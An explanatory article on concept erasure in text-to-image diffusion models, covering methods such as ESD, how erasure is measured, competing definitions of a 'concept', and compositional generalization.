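# What counts as a "concept" when testing whether a generative model has unlearned it

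## What does it mean to erase a concept from an image generator, and how is it usually tested?

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model, or the way people run it, so that it no longer produces a chosen kind of content. Some researchers call it concept unlearning. The content to erase is the *target concept*, which can be nearly anything a person can name and recognise in a picture, such as Van Gogh's style, Mickey Mouse, Barack Obama's face, nudity, or a church. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture. Much of it concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of these models whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download.

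### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, a neural network learns to predict the random noise that has been added, in varying amounts, to real images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts, for perhaps fifty steps, until a clean image is left. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the version that Stable Diffusion uses, in which the network works on a compressed code of the image (a latent) rather than on pixels. A decoder turns the finished latent into a picture.

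A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that places texts and images in one shared space, with captions near the images they fit. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes two kinds of attention layer in the denoising network. Self-attention layers pass information between regions of the image, while cross-attention layers pass information from the words of the prompt to those regions at every denoising step.

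A further device, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the usual form. During training the caption is now and then an empty string, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) explains, so the same network also learns to predict noise with no prompt at all. Write $\epsilon(x_t, c, t)$ for the noise that the network predicts in the noisy latent $x_t$ at step $t$ with prompt $c$, and $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ for its prediction without a prompt. Each step then uses the combination

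$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)].$$

The term in brackets is the difference that the prompt makes, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, a number above 1, amplifies it. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that stronger guidance makes pictures fit the prompt better but differ less from one another.

Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction and speed at which to move the latent) instead of noise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, use one notation for both kinds of model, since both build an image by repeated predictions that depend on the prompt. Erasure research has been slow to adopt the newer models. Of the 23 methods that Li and colleagues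 tabulate, 20 have results or code for the first version of Stable Diffusion, and six for FLUX.

### Why erase, and why not retrain

Image generators learn from billions of images scraped from the web, and some of what they learn is unwelcome. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples sexually explicit output, deepfake pornography, trademarked symbols and the imitation of living artists, several of whom had sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) argues that every creator should have the right to opt out of a large model at any time, for any image.

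The most direct way to remove a concept is to delete the images that show it and train the model again, but this takes too much computation to repeat for every artist who asks. It also did not work very well in the one large attempt that Gandikota and colleagues examined. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained for 150,000 GPU hours on a set of about five billion images, which its makers had filtered for explicit content. Gandikota and colleagues ran it on the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. The retrained model produced 417 such pictures, compared with 796 from the older, unfiltered Stable Diffusion 1.4.

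A filter on the finished pictures is easy to add, and the first Stable Diffusion release included one. But when the code is public, anyone can switch the filter off. Editing the model's weights is therefore appealing, and Kumari and colleagues could do it in about five minutes per concept.

### One method in detail

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, Erased Stable Diffusion or ESD, is old by the standards of this field, but later papers still compare themselves with it and its logic is easy to follow. It needs no pictures of the target concept, only its name. It starts from a wish about probabilities:

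$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

$\theta^*$ is the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\theta$ is the weights being edited; $x$ is an image and $c$ is the name of the target concept. $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ is the original model's probability for the label $c$ given the image. The exponent $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit therefore makes an image that is plainly a Van Gogh much less likely relative to one with nothing of Van Gogh in it.

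Nobody can train on that expression directly. With Bayes' rule, and with a standard result that links the slope of a log-probability to a noise prediction, Gandikota and colleagues turned it into a target for the network. Write $d$ for $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)$, the difference that the name makes to the frozen model's prediction. Given the name, the edited model should then predict

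$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,d.$$

This $d$ is the bracket from the guidance formula, now with a minus sign in front. A thousand rounds of training are enough. In each round, the edited model partly generates an image from the prompt "Van Gogh". The frozen model makes two predictions from this unfinished image, one with the prompt and one without, and the difference between them is the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction. Training then adjusts the edited model so that the same prompt shifts its prediction in the opposite direction.

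Suppose, for illustration, that at one point of the latent the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", so the name contributes +0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the edited model learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for the name. If the prediction without a prompt has not moved, then at a guidance scale of 7.5 the original model's guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, and the edited model's is 0.2 − 7.5 × 0.3 = −2.05. The erased name therefore still has a large effect on the picture, in the opposite direction, rather than acting like a meaningless string.

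The goal formula covers all images, whatever the prompt, but the training target covers only the network's prediction when it is given $c$. How far the edit reaches beyond the name depends on which weights training may change, so Gandikota and colleagues made two variants. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt's words enter the network. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name and leaves other painters' styles mostly unchanged. ESD-u edits everything except cross-attention and weakens the visual features whether or not the prompt names them. They recommended ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in response to prompts that don't ask for it.

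Kumari and colleagues retrain the model so that the target's name produces a broader "anchor" concept, such as an ordinary cat instead of Grumpy Cat. Closed-form methods, a category in Kim and Qi's *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), achieve a similar result by solving one equation for new cross-attention weights, without a training loop. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the guidance or the encoded prompt, or have a language model rewrite the request. Other methods add small gated modules to the network or prune the units that respond most to the concept.

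### The usual test

Having edited the model, researchers ask it for the very thing they erased. They type the concept's name into a stock prompt, generate some hundreds of images, and count how many still show the concept. Kim and Qi give the count as

$$\text{ESR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f(SD'(y_i)) = c_{\text{erase}}\big),$$

where $SD'$ is the edited model, $y_i$ is one of $N$ prompts, $f$ is a classifier that someone else has already trained, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the classifier sees the erased concept and 0 when it does not. ESR stands for "erasure success rate", confusingly, since a lower value means a better erasure. Li and colleagues report one minus such a score, so that higher is better. Readers who compare papers need to check which way the number runs.

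To test the erasure of objects, Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with a different one of ten easily recognised classes removed. They generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and ran a standard image classifier (a ResNet-50) on them. They reported the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the class in the prompt.

| Erased class | That class, before | That class, after | Other nine, before | Other nine, after |
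|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 75.8 | 49.4 |
| Parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 76.0 | 65.4 |
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 78.7 | 71.6 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 |

The average result looks good, but results vary widely between classes. Erasing French horns removed almost all of them, but also cut accuracy on the other classes by about a third. Erasing churches mostly failed, because the model still drew them, only without crosses, their most obvious feature.

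A classifier needs a fixed list of classes, which is awkward for a named cartoon cat. The common alternative is the CLIP score, which measures how similar the generated image is to the concept's name in CLIP's shared space. Kumari and colleagues add CLIP accuracy, which checks whether an image is closer to "Grumpy Cat" or to the anchor "cat". Later tests follow the same procedure with more specialised tools. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) uses a celebrity detector for faces, a nudity detector for nudity, and a text-image model that picks among 1,119 artists for styles. For characters and products, it asks a vision-language model a yes-or-no question.

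The other half of the test measures *retention*, how well the edited model still produces everything else. Researchers usually generate images from the captions of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They check that the CLIP score between caption and image has not fallen, and that the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of the generated images differ from those of real ones, has not risen. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), another survey, also lists success rate, FID and CLIP score as the widely adopted metrics.

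Tests on COCO can miss the damage that erasing a concept does to a model. When Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity with $\eta = 3$, the CLIP score on COCO fell only from 0.1592 to 0.1586, but accuracy on images of ordinary objects fell by 14%. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also argues that CLIP on COCO mainly reflects overall usability, and it adds tests of concepts close to the target, such as cameras after guns are erased. Chatthee and colleagues test 50 other celebrities after erasing one.

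The automatic measures used in these tests also have problems. FID depends heavily on the number of images used, and there is no agreed number. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports an FID of 115.27 for an unedited model on 480 captions and 21.32 for the same model on 10,000. Automatic classifiers are a greater worry. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure, compared three of them with hand labels on images from three erasure methods. All three classifiers did well on images from ordinary Stable Diffusion but substantially worse on images from the erased models, which are the ones the test depends on.

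CLIP scores and the classifiers can also rank methods differently. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. One of them, gradient ascent, trains the model to do worse on the target concept. It ranked second by classifier, with the concept detected in only 0.6% of images, but last by CLIP score.

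To check erasure with human judges, Gandikota and colleagues showed thirteen participants five real works by an artist and one further image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Images from the unedited model averaged 3.21, and images from the model edited with ESD-x averaged 1.12. Genuine works by the artist averaged only 3.85, and works by a similar artist averaged 3.16. Thirteen raters are too few to make these averages precise, but they evidently found it hard to tell where one artist's style stops and another's begins.

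### A test of a word

All seven methods Lu and colleagues tested appear to work when the edited models are asked for the concept by name. The models produced it in at most 4.4% of images, according to the classifier, and otherwise drew a coherent picture of something else. Researchers often read that as success, because an unedited model does the same when given a gibberish prompt. Lu and colleagues doubt this inference, since a model might draw something else because it can no longer draw the target, or because the edit steers it away whenever the prompt names the target. Researchers can't tell which from the pictures alone.

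The test prompts are also narrow. When Kumari and colleagues edited only the representation of the words, a slight misspelling of the name brought the concept back, though the concept stayed erased when they edited the cross-attention layers. Chatthee and colleagues erase "naked person" and test the erasure with a few close variants, such as "nude woman". ESD-x passes such tests partly because Gandikota and colleagues designed it to act where the name enters the model. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, trace this narrow testing to early studies that defined unlearning as the absence of the concept when it is the input. They object that such an edit only changes which output goes with which input, so the model may still make the same picture for another prompt.

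Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method can remove a concept from a model permanently. Someone who reads this about Van Gogh will take it to cover the swirling skies as well as the two words. Lu and colleagues ask whether it should also cover Edvard Munch, whose style is related, but leave the question open. Researchers cannot answer it by typing "Van Gogh" into the edited model. They first have to decide which pictures count as Van Gogh, and they have not agreed on how to do that.

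## What have researchers meant by a "concept"?

Early work used "concept" very broadly. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defined a concept as "an intuited object of thought" and included identities, objects, styles, relations between objects, poses and behaviour. Researchers can't score an image against this definition. To judge whether an erased model has produced the target, they need the concept's *extension*, the set of outputs that count as showing it. In practice, they specify the extension with a word, a set of prompts, a classifier, a direction inside the model, or a collection of training images. Many papers use one of these to erase the concept and another to test the result.

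### A word

Most methods identify the target by its name. *SELECT* (2025) describes them as redirection from a target to an anchor and writes the general goal as

$$\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c),\, f_W(a)\big) + \lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(R),\, f_W(R)\big).$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the edit to them, and $f$ is the model's behaviour on a prompt. $D$ measures how far two behaviours differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the terms. The left-hand term makes the edited model treat the target $c$ as the original model treated the anchor $a$. The right-hand term keeps the model's behaviour on other concepts $R$ unchanged. The target enters the formula only as the text $c$.

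This definition takes little effort to use and is easy to repeat, but a word doesn't reliably identify a set of pictures. "Apple", for instance, names both a fruit and a company. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe two problems with defining a concept by a keyword. A keyword misses other ways of asking for the same thing, such as "the first Black U.S. president" for Barack Obama. Erasing a keyword also affects related words, because the model represents them in overlapping ways. Erasing "man" damages "woman", since both draw on the same faces and bodies.

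### A set of prompts

Pham and colleagues replace the single name with about twenty prompts that put it in different contexts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill waving". A language model writes the prompts, and the researchers keep those that reliably produce the target in the unedited model. In the notation of the earlier section, with $k$ for a context drawn from a set $K$, the erasing part of the goal becomes

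$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{k \in K}\,\big\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, k + c,\, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\, k + a,\, t) \big\|^2.$$

The edited model should respond to "Henry Cavill waving" as the original model responded to "a man waving". Because both prompts include waving, training does not push the model to erase it.

They added this to five existing methods. ESD, AP, AGE and ACE retrain the network, while UCE is a closed-form method. For celebrities and Mario, the table shows a vision-language model's percentage ratings of how much each picture resembled the target. For nudity, it shows the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in pictures from the I2P prompts. Lower is better throughout, and each cell shows the keyword version followed by the version with varied prompts.

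| Method | Ten celebrities | Mario | Exposed body parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 16.25 → 13.50 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 21.78 → 26.58 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.55 → 6.10 | 12.70 → 8.60 | 355 → 172 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 11.03 → 6.00 | 300 → 244 |
| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 0.28 → 1.05 | 39 → 49 |

The varied prompts usually improve erasure and often improve retention too. With AP, the score for celebrities the edit should have left intact rose from 14.97 to 51.15. But the gains are less consistent than Pham and colleagues claim. UCE got worse at erasing Mario, and its retention of other celebrities fell from 31.42 to 24.40. Their summary of 50 comparisons lists 36 wins and 6 ties, which leaves 8 losses.

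In their tests on objects, each version of ESD worked best on the kind of prompt that had defined the concept in training. They erased five objects at once and counted how often the erased object was missing from a classifier's top five guesses, so a higher number is better. On plain prompts such as "Image of Cassette Player", keyword ESD succeeded 93.4% of the time. When the prompt put the cassette player on a stage floor during band practice, or gave another object a similar setting, success fell to 64.4%. ESD trained on varied prompts succeeded 86.4% of the time on prompts with a setting but only 69.2% on plain ones. Pham and colleagues call the gaps on plain prompts "minor differences", although the failure rate rose from about 7% with keyword ESD to about 31% with varied prompts.

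The new definition is also closer to the old one than the paper's title suggests, because all the training prompts that Pham and colleagues describe still contain the target's name. To test a prompt without the name, they described a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick moustache and blue overalls, in a Nintendo-style cartoon. Varying the training prompts improved the result only slightly, with a resemblance to Mario of 33.75, compared with 38.13 for keyword AP. The improvement was much larger in a test taken from Lu and colleagues, which kept the name in the prompt and added noise during generation. There, resemblance to the erased celebrities fell from 39.63 to 14.94.

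A related definition treats a concept as a region of the text encoder's output instead of a set of prompts. Pham and colleagues added noise to a prompt's embedding (the numbers that the encoder makes from it) and found that the model usually still drew the concept, so many nearby embeddings produce the same concept. They applied this idea to UCE, which works directly on embeddings, by mixing the embedding of a celebrity's name with those of phrases like "a man", at 99.9% name and 0.1% phrase. At 90% name, erasure hardly changed, but the retention score for other celebrities fell from 24.40 to 13.10. A celebrity's region evidently begins to overlap with other celebrities' regions very close to the name's own embedding.

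### The images a classifier accepts

Since the complaint is usually about pictures, it seems natural to define the concept by pictures. *CoreUnlearn* (2026) does this with a classifier $g$ and the target's label $\ell_u$. An output $x$ counts as erased if

$$\arg\max g(x) \neq \ell_u,$$

that is, if the classifier's top label is anything other than the target. The prompt no longer matters, so the definition covers descriptions, misspellings and accidents. *CoreUnlearn* also looks for an output that meets this condition while staying as close as possible to the original picture. That is sensible for retention, but it shows how little the condition demands. A church can lose the label "church" and still look like a church to everyone else.

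The concept then covers whatever the classifier recognises, including its mistakes. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) measured the recall of several common detectors, meaning the share of true examples that each one finds. On pictures from unedited Stable Diffusion, NudeNet found 56.9% of the nude images, and Q16, a general detector of harmful images, found 5.8%. ResNet-50 found 75.8% of the churches. Almost everything NudeNet and ResNet-50 flagged was correct, so nearly all their errors were missed examples, which make an erasure look more successful than it is. Liu and colleagues trained a replacement that found 99% of the nude images, though this figure also comes from an unedited model's pictures.

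Researchers using the same detector can still count different things as nudity. Pham and colleagues count eight kinds of body part that NudeNet reports, including armpits, bellies and feet. Liu and colleagues count only breasts, genitals, buttocks and the anus. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 381 of the 743 detections in Pham and colleagues' unedited model, so about half of those detections would not be nudity by Liu and colleagues' definition.

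### A direction inside the model

*Differential Vector Erasure* defines a concept by what happens during generation. Its method is for flow-matching models. At each step it takes the velocity $v$ that the model predicts for the latent $z_t$ when given an anchor, and subtracts the velocity for the target's name:

$$\Delta v = v(z_t, t, a) - v(z_t, t, c).$$

This difference represents the concept. While a user's picture forms, the method measures how far the user's velocity points along it:

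$$s = \frac{v_{\text{user}} \cdot \Delta v}{\|\Delta v\|}.$$

A strongly negative $s$ means the picture is heading towards the target. If $s$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method pushes the velocity towards the anchor by $\gamma(\tau - s)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. The published settings are $\tau = -15$ and $\gamma = 3$. A picture with a score of −20 gets a push of 3 × 5 = 15, which brings the score to −5, while a picture with a score of −10 gets no push.

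In principle, this covers any prompt that moves the model in the same direction, whether or not it names the target. But the direction still comes from a name, and it changes with the anchor. Measuring nudity against "a clothed person" may give a different direction than measuring it against "a landscape". Scores also vary around zero even for unrelated pictures, so the boundary of the concept is a threshold that someone chose.

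Lu and colleagues describe a concept as a region instead of a direction. At each step $t$, the set $\mathcal{M}_C$ contains the intermediate latents that correspond to images containing concept $C$. This set depends on another, $\mathcal{S}_C$, which contains the finished images that "semantically express" the concept, and someone still has to decide which images do.

### The influence of training examples

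In the older field of machine unlearning, the target is data. Let $D$ be the training set, $D_c$ the examples to forget, and $A$ the training procedure. The aim is a model that could have come from $A(D \setminus D_c)$, that is, from training without those examples. Liu and colleagues also introduce unlearning as erasing the influence of part of the training data, but their formal conditions concern only prompts and outputs. Zhang and colleagues reject the data-based definition for concepts. They want to remove both a small set of reference pictures and the idea behind them, and they define forgetting as separating the concept's prompts from its visual content.

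The data definition suits a photographer who wants the influence of particular photographs removed. It suits "Van Gogh" less well, because someone must first find every image that contains a Van Gogh, including photographs with a poster of one in the background. Removing the influence of a photograph of Obama also removes some of what the model learned from it about suits, flags and microphones, while the model may have learned a lot about his face from pictures that nobody listed.

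### One batch of pictures, four scores

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a developer has erased "dog" from a model and generates 100 pictures. Forty come from the plain prompt "a photo of a dog", thirty from prompts that describe a scene using the word, and thirty from prompts that avoid it, such as "a corgi" or "a pet on a sofa". A person and a classifier each check the pictures for dogs, and a monitor records whether the model's internal score for "dog" crossed a threshold during generation.

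| Prompts | Pictures | Person sees a dog | Classifier says dog | Score crosses threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain name | 40 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Name in a scene | 30 | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| No name | 30 | 21 | 15 | 20 |

- **Keyword:** only the forty plain prompts count. The person sees no dog in 38 of them, so the success rate is 95%.
- **Set of prompts:** the seventy prompts with the name count, and 59 pictures have no dog, which gives 84%.
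- **Classifier:** all 100 pictures count, and the classifier flags 22, which gives 78%. It has missed ten dogs that the person saw.
- **Internal direction:** the score crossed the threshold 42 times, which gives 58%. Some of those pictures contain no visible dog.

The developer could truthfully report any of these figures. The training-data definition gives no figure, because no one can tell from the pictures alone which training examples shaped them.

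### Five kinds of target

All of this assumes that a picture passes when the target is absent. Liu and colleagues argue that a pass should depend on what kind of thing the target is. Their scheme, CatIGMU, asks whether the target fills the whole picture or only part of it, and then whether it is abstract or concrete. It ends in five kinds of target: style, entity (a thing, person or brand), status (a condition, such as being naked), property (such as a colour) and collective concept (such as violence or harassment). These are their expectations for some typical targets:

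| Target | Kind | Fills the picture? | What a passing picture shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Style | Yes | The same scene, realistic or in another style |
| Ocean | Entity | Yes | A blank or other default image |
| Nudity | Status | No | The same person in the same place, clothed |
| White, in "white dog" | Property | No | The same dog in another colour |
| Violence | Collective concept | No | The same scene with harmless elements instead |
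| Apple on a table | Entity | No | The table, empty or with something else on it |

A black square would pass for every row under the usual count of successes, but under CatIGMU it passes only for the ocean, where hardly anything would be left to keep. To make this judgment, testers need a baseline. Liu and colleagues measure how much the erased model's pictures differ from those the original model makes from the same prompt without the target words. For nudity and named people, they also run a person detector, because a model that avoids nudity by drawing empty beaches has unnecessarily removed the people too.

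The scheme also separates targets that depend on something else in the picture, as nudity depends on a person, from those that barely do, such as a dog, which doesn't need to be white. This distinction affects how much of a picture an edit should change, and earlier papers ignored it when they grouped "Van Gogh", "church" and "nudity" together as concepts.

Liu and colleagues' formal version is less useful. It requires that for a target prompt $t$, the edited model $\mathcal{M}_u$ and the original $\mathcal{M}$ have no images in common, $\mathcal{M}_u(t) \cap \mathcal{M}(t) = \emptyset$, and that for any other prompt $p$, the edited model produce only images the original could have produced, $\mathcal{M}_u(p) \subseteq \mathcal{M}(p)$. Read literally, the condition on $t$ would allow the edited model to produce a new Van Gogh, as long as the original could not have made it. In practice they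 rely on classifiers instead. They also admit that some targets fit several categories and that their tests cover only requests that use a keyword. CatIGMU specifies what should replace an apple but not what counts as an apple, and they say it is extremely hard to tell which features make something a particular person or object.

### Subtypes, supertypes and substitutes

Broad concepts contain narrower ones. *GrOCE* (2025) illustrates the erasure of "monster" with prompts for a mummy, a zombie, the Hydra and the Chimera, none of which contain the word. That is a reasonable reading of "monster", though a museum might still want a model that can generate mummies. The example for "violence" is two men fighting, which also describes a boxing match.

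The same hierarchy matters when a developer chooses what the model should draw instead. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested this on 25 objects in five groups of related things, such as dog breeds or vehicles. They generated 500 pictures of each object before and after an erasure and counted how often a classifier listed the object among its top five guesses. When they erased the English springer, a breed of spaniel, by mapping it to an empty prompt, the classifier stopped recognizing springers and recognized the other breeds in the group much less often. Objects outside the group were unaffected, except for bell cotes and oboes, which the model already drew poorly.

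They then erased one concept from each group with seven substitutes. A synonym, such as "waste collection vehicle" for "garbage truck", did the least damage to other concepts but was the worst at erasing the target. Unrelated substitutes did about as much damage as an empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, closely related concepts preserved other concepts best, such as another spaniel for the springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. Using a closely related concept is awkward when the target is a person, since the closest concept to one celebrity may be another celebrity.

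A broader category works as a substitute only if the target is a small part of it, so "pet" is probably not a safe substitute for "dog". If the original model draws a dog in 60% of its pictures of "a pet", a model edited to map "dog" perfectly to "pet" will still draw a dog 60% of the time when asked for a dog. Training won't reduce that number, because Bui and colleagues' formula, like most, includes a term that preserves the substitute's own pictures. Mapping "English springer" to "dog" is much safer, provided that few of the model's dogs are springers.

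### Other names for the same thing

In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) account for different names for the same target. They use a language model to list related concepts that should be erased with the target and similar but distinct concepts that should be kept. They report better erasure than earlier methods for objects, people and fictional characters. The lists define a concept better than a single word does, and because they are written down, other people can dispute them. But the definition now depends on the language model's output, so a nickname it omits is outside the target.

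Shared words cause the opposite mistake. Zhang and colleagues warn that deleting the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) for "Hillary Clinton" could stop a model from drawing Bill Clinton. Descriptions are even harder to assign to a concept. "The first Black U.S. president" refers to only one man, so it belongs with his name. But "a stocky plumber in a red hat" could describe Mario or just a plumber, and you can tell which only from the finished picture.

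### Van Gogh and Munch

The definitions give different answers to Lu and colleagues' question about Munch. Under a keyword definition, Munch's style stays in the model, except for accidental damage. It also stays under a style-classifier definition, as long as the classifier can tell Munch from Van Gogh. Human raters in Gandikota and colleagues' study found it hard to tell similar artists apart. If the concept is an internal direction, the answer depends on the threshold. The training-data definition removes Van Gogh's paintings but keeps Munch's, including anything Munch took from Van Gogh.

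Lu and colleagues suggest that erasing Van Gogh might call for erasing Munch but not the reverse, because one style may have influenced the other. Munch was the younger painter, so removing Van Gogh's contribution to art might mean removing parts of Munch. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one object can have stronger side effects on another than the reverse, but this asymmetry comes from how a model stores objects, not from who painted first. According to Lu and colleagues, current methods can't control such effects.

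The reason for the erasure is a better guide to what it should cover. If an artist has asked to be left out, which Kumari and colleagues think every creator may do, the request covers only that artist's work. Erasing Van Gogh should then leave Munch intact, even if some of the remaining pictures look rather like Van Gogh's. For nudity, a developer may prefer to erase too much, because borderline pictures are the most likely to cause harm.

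## How do generative models make things they were never shown?

OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), which announced an early text-to-image model, describes pictures of things that do not exist. NDTV repeated one of the stranger captions, "snail made of harp", and Dazed's *This AI will turn your weird descriptions into actual images* mentioned a "giraffe turtle chimera" and an armchair in the shape of an avocado. The web has many pictures of snails and harps but few of snails made of harps, so the model had presumably combined things it learned separately.

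Researchers call the ability to produce combinations that did not occur in the training data *compositional generalization*. The snail and the harp are *component concepts*, simpler concepts that make up a larger one. A *combination* is two or more component concepts in one output in a specified relation, so a snail beside a harp is a different combination from a snail made of a harp. This ability might let a model rebuild an erased concept from components it still has, so researchers also test combinations after erasure.

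The harp-snail is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI generated 512 pictures for each caption and showed only the 32 that CLIP ranked highest, and outsiders could not search the training data for something similar. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, found better evidence in a model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs. The model could draw "a cow jumping over a candlestick", a combination definitely absent from that set.

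### Adding prompts together

The simplest way to get a new combination is to give the model two prompts and add their effects. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) derives a rule for this in terms of the *score*, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, the direction in which to change an image $x$ to make it more probable. A diffusion model's noise prediction is the score multiplied by a negative number, so the rule also applies to noise predictions.

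Suppose you want images that show both $c_1$ and $c_2$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(x)\, p(c_1, c_2 \mid x).$$

Now assume that the two concepts are conditionally independent given the image. This means that once you have the image, learning that one label applies to it tells you nothing more about whether the other does. The last factor then splits into $p(c_1 \mid x)\,p(c_2 \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule again, each of these is proportional to $p(x \mid c_i)/p(x)$, so

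$$p(x \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(x)\,\frac{p(x \mid c_1)}{p(x)}\,\frac{p(x \mid c_2)}{p(x)}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and taking slopes gives the score of the conjunction:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_1, c_2) = \nabla_x \log p(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{2}\big[\nabla_x \log p(x \mid c_i) - \nabla_x \log p(x)\big].$$

In words, you start with the score for images in general and add one difference term per concept. In the notation of the first section, and with a weight $w_i$ for how strongly each concept should count, every denoising step uses

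$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t, t) + \sum_i w_i\,[\epsilon(x_t, c_i, t) - \epsilon(x_t, t)].$$

If the model predicts 0.2 at some point without a prompt, 0.5 for "dog" and 0.1 for "red hat", then with both concepts weighted at 1 the combined prediction is 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.2) + (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.4. With a single concept, the rule is ordinary guidance. Liu, Li and colleagues also subtracted a concept's term to steer away from that concept, and ESD trains the model's weights to reproduce the same kind of subtraction.

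The rule needs no further training. Liu, Li and colleagues tested it on CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. Their model had learned from images of one to five objects, with only one object's position labelled in each image. They then asked it for objects at two or three positions at once. In a second test, they combined descriptions of relations, such as one object being behind another. The figures in brackets are the accuracy expected if each part succeeded or failed independently, at the rate for a single part.

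| Parts requested | Positions, accuracy (%) | Relations, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 59.2 (74.7) | 21.8 (36.5) |
| 3 | 31.4 (64.5) | 2.8 (22.0) |

This was much better on positions than the strongest earlier method, which scored 7.3% with three objects. But both columns are well below the figures in brackets, so combining the parts caused errors that drawing them one at a time did not.

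### When the rule fails

The independence assumption does almost no harm for a finished picture, because the picture already shows whether it contains a dog and whether it contains a red hat. However, the model applies the rule at every step, including the early ones, when the picture is mostly noise. Suppose a blur has an even chance of becoming a dog or a horse and almost no chance of becoming both. The rule multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gives "both" a 25% chance, so the two prompts pull the blur in different directions.

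Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, show what can come of this. They added "photo of a dog" to "photo, with red hat" and got the intended picture, but adding "photo of a dog" to "photo of a horse" went wrong, because both prompts control the subject. Liu, Li and colleagues had seen similar failures, usually when both things belonged in the centre of the image. A bird and a flower became one object with the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower, and a dog and a sofa became a furry sofa. (Someone who wanted a giraffe-turtle chimera would call that a success.)

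Bradley and colleagues also point out a deeper problem with the derivation. Suppose every training image contains exactly one object. Images with an object in the lower left then never have one in the upper right, so $p(x \mid c_1)$ is zero for any image with both, and the product is zero too. The formula, followed exactly, can produce rare combinations but never new ones. When they tested this case, combining many positions often produced images with no objects.

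Their remedy was to measure each difference against an empty scene instead of against images in general. The same single-object models could then place several objects at once, though quality dropped as the number grew. The reason is easiest to see if each concept $i$ controls its own region $M_i$ of the image and leaves everything else as it is in a shared background $p_b$. Outside its region, a concept's difference term is zero. The terms never interfere, so the probability of a combined image is a product with one factor for each region:

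$$p_1(x_{M_1})\; p_2(x_{M_2}) \cdots p_k(x_{M_k})\; p_b(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

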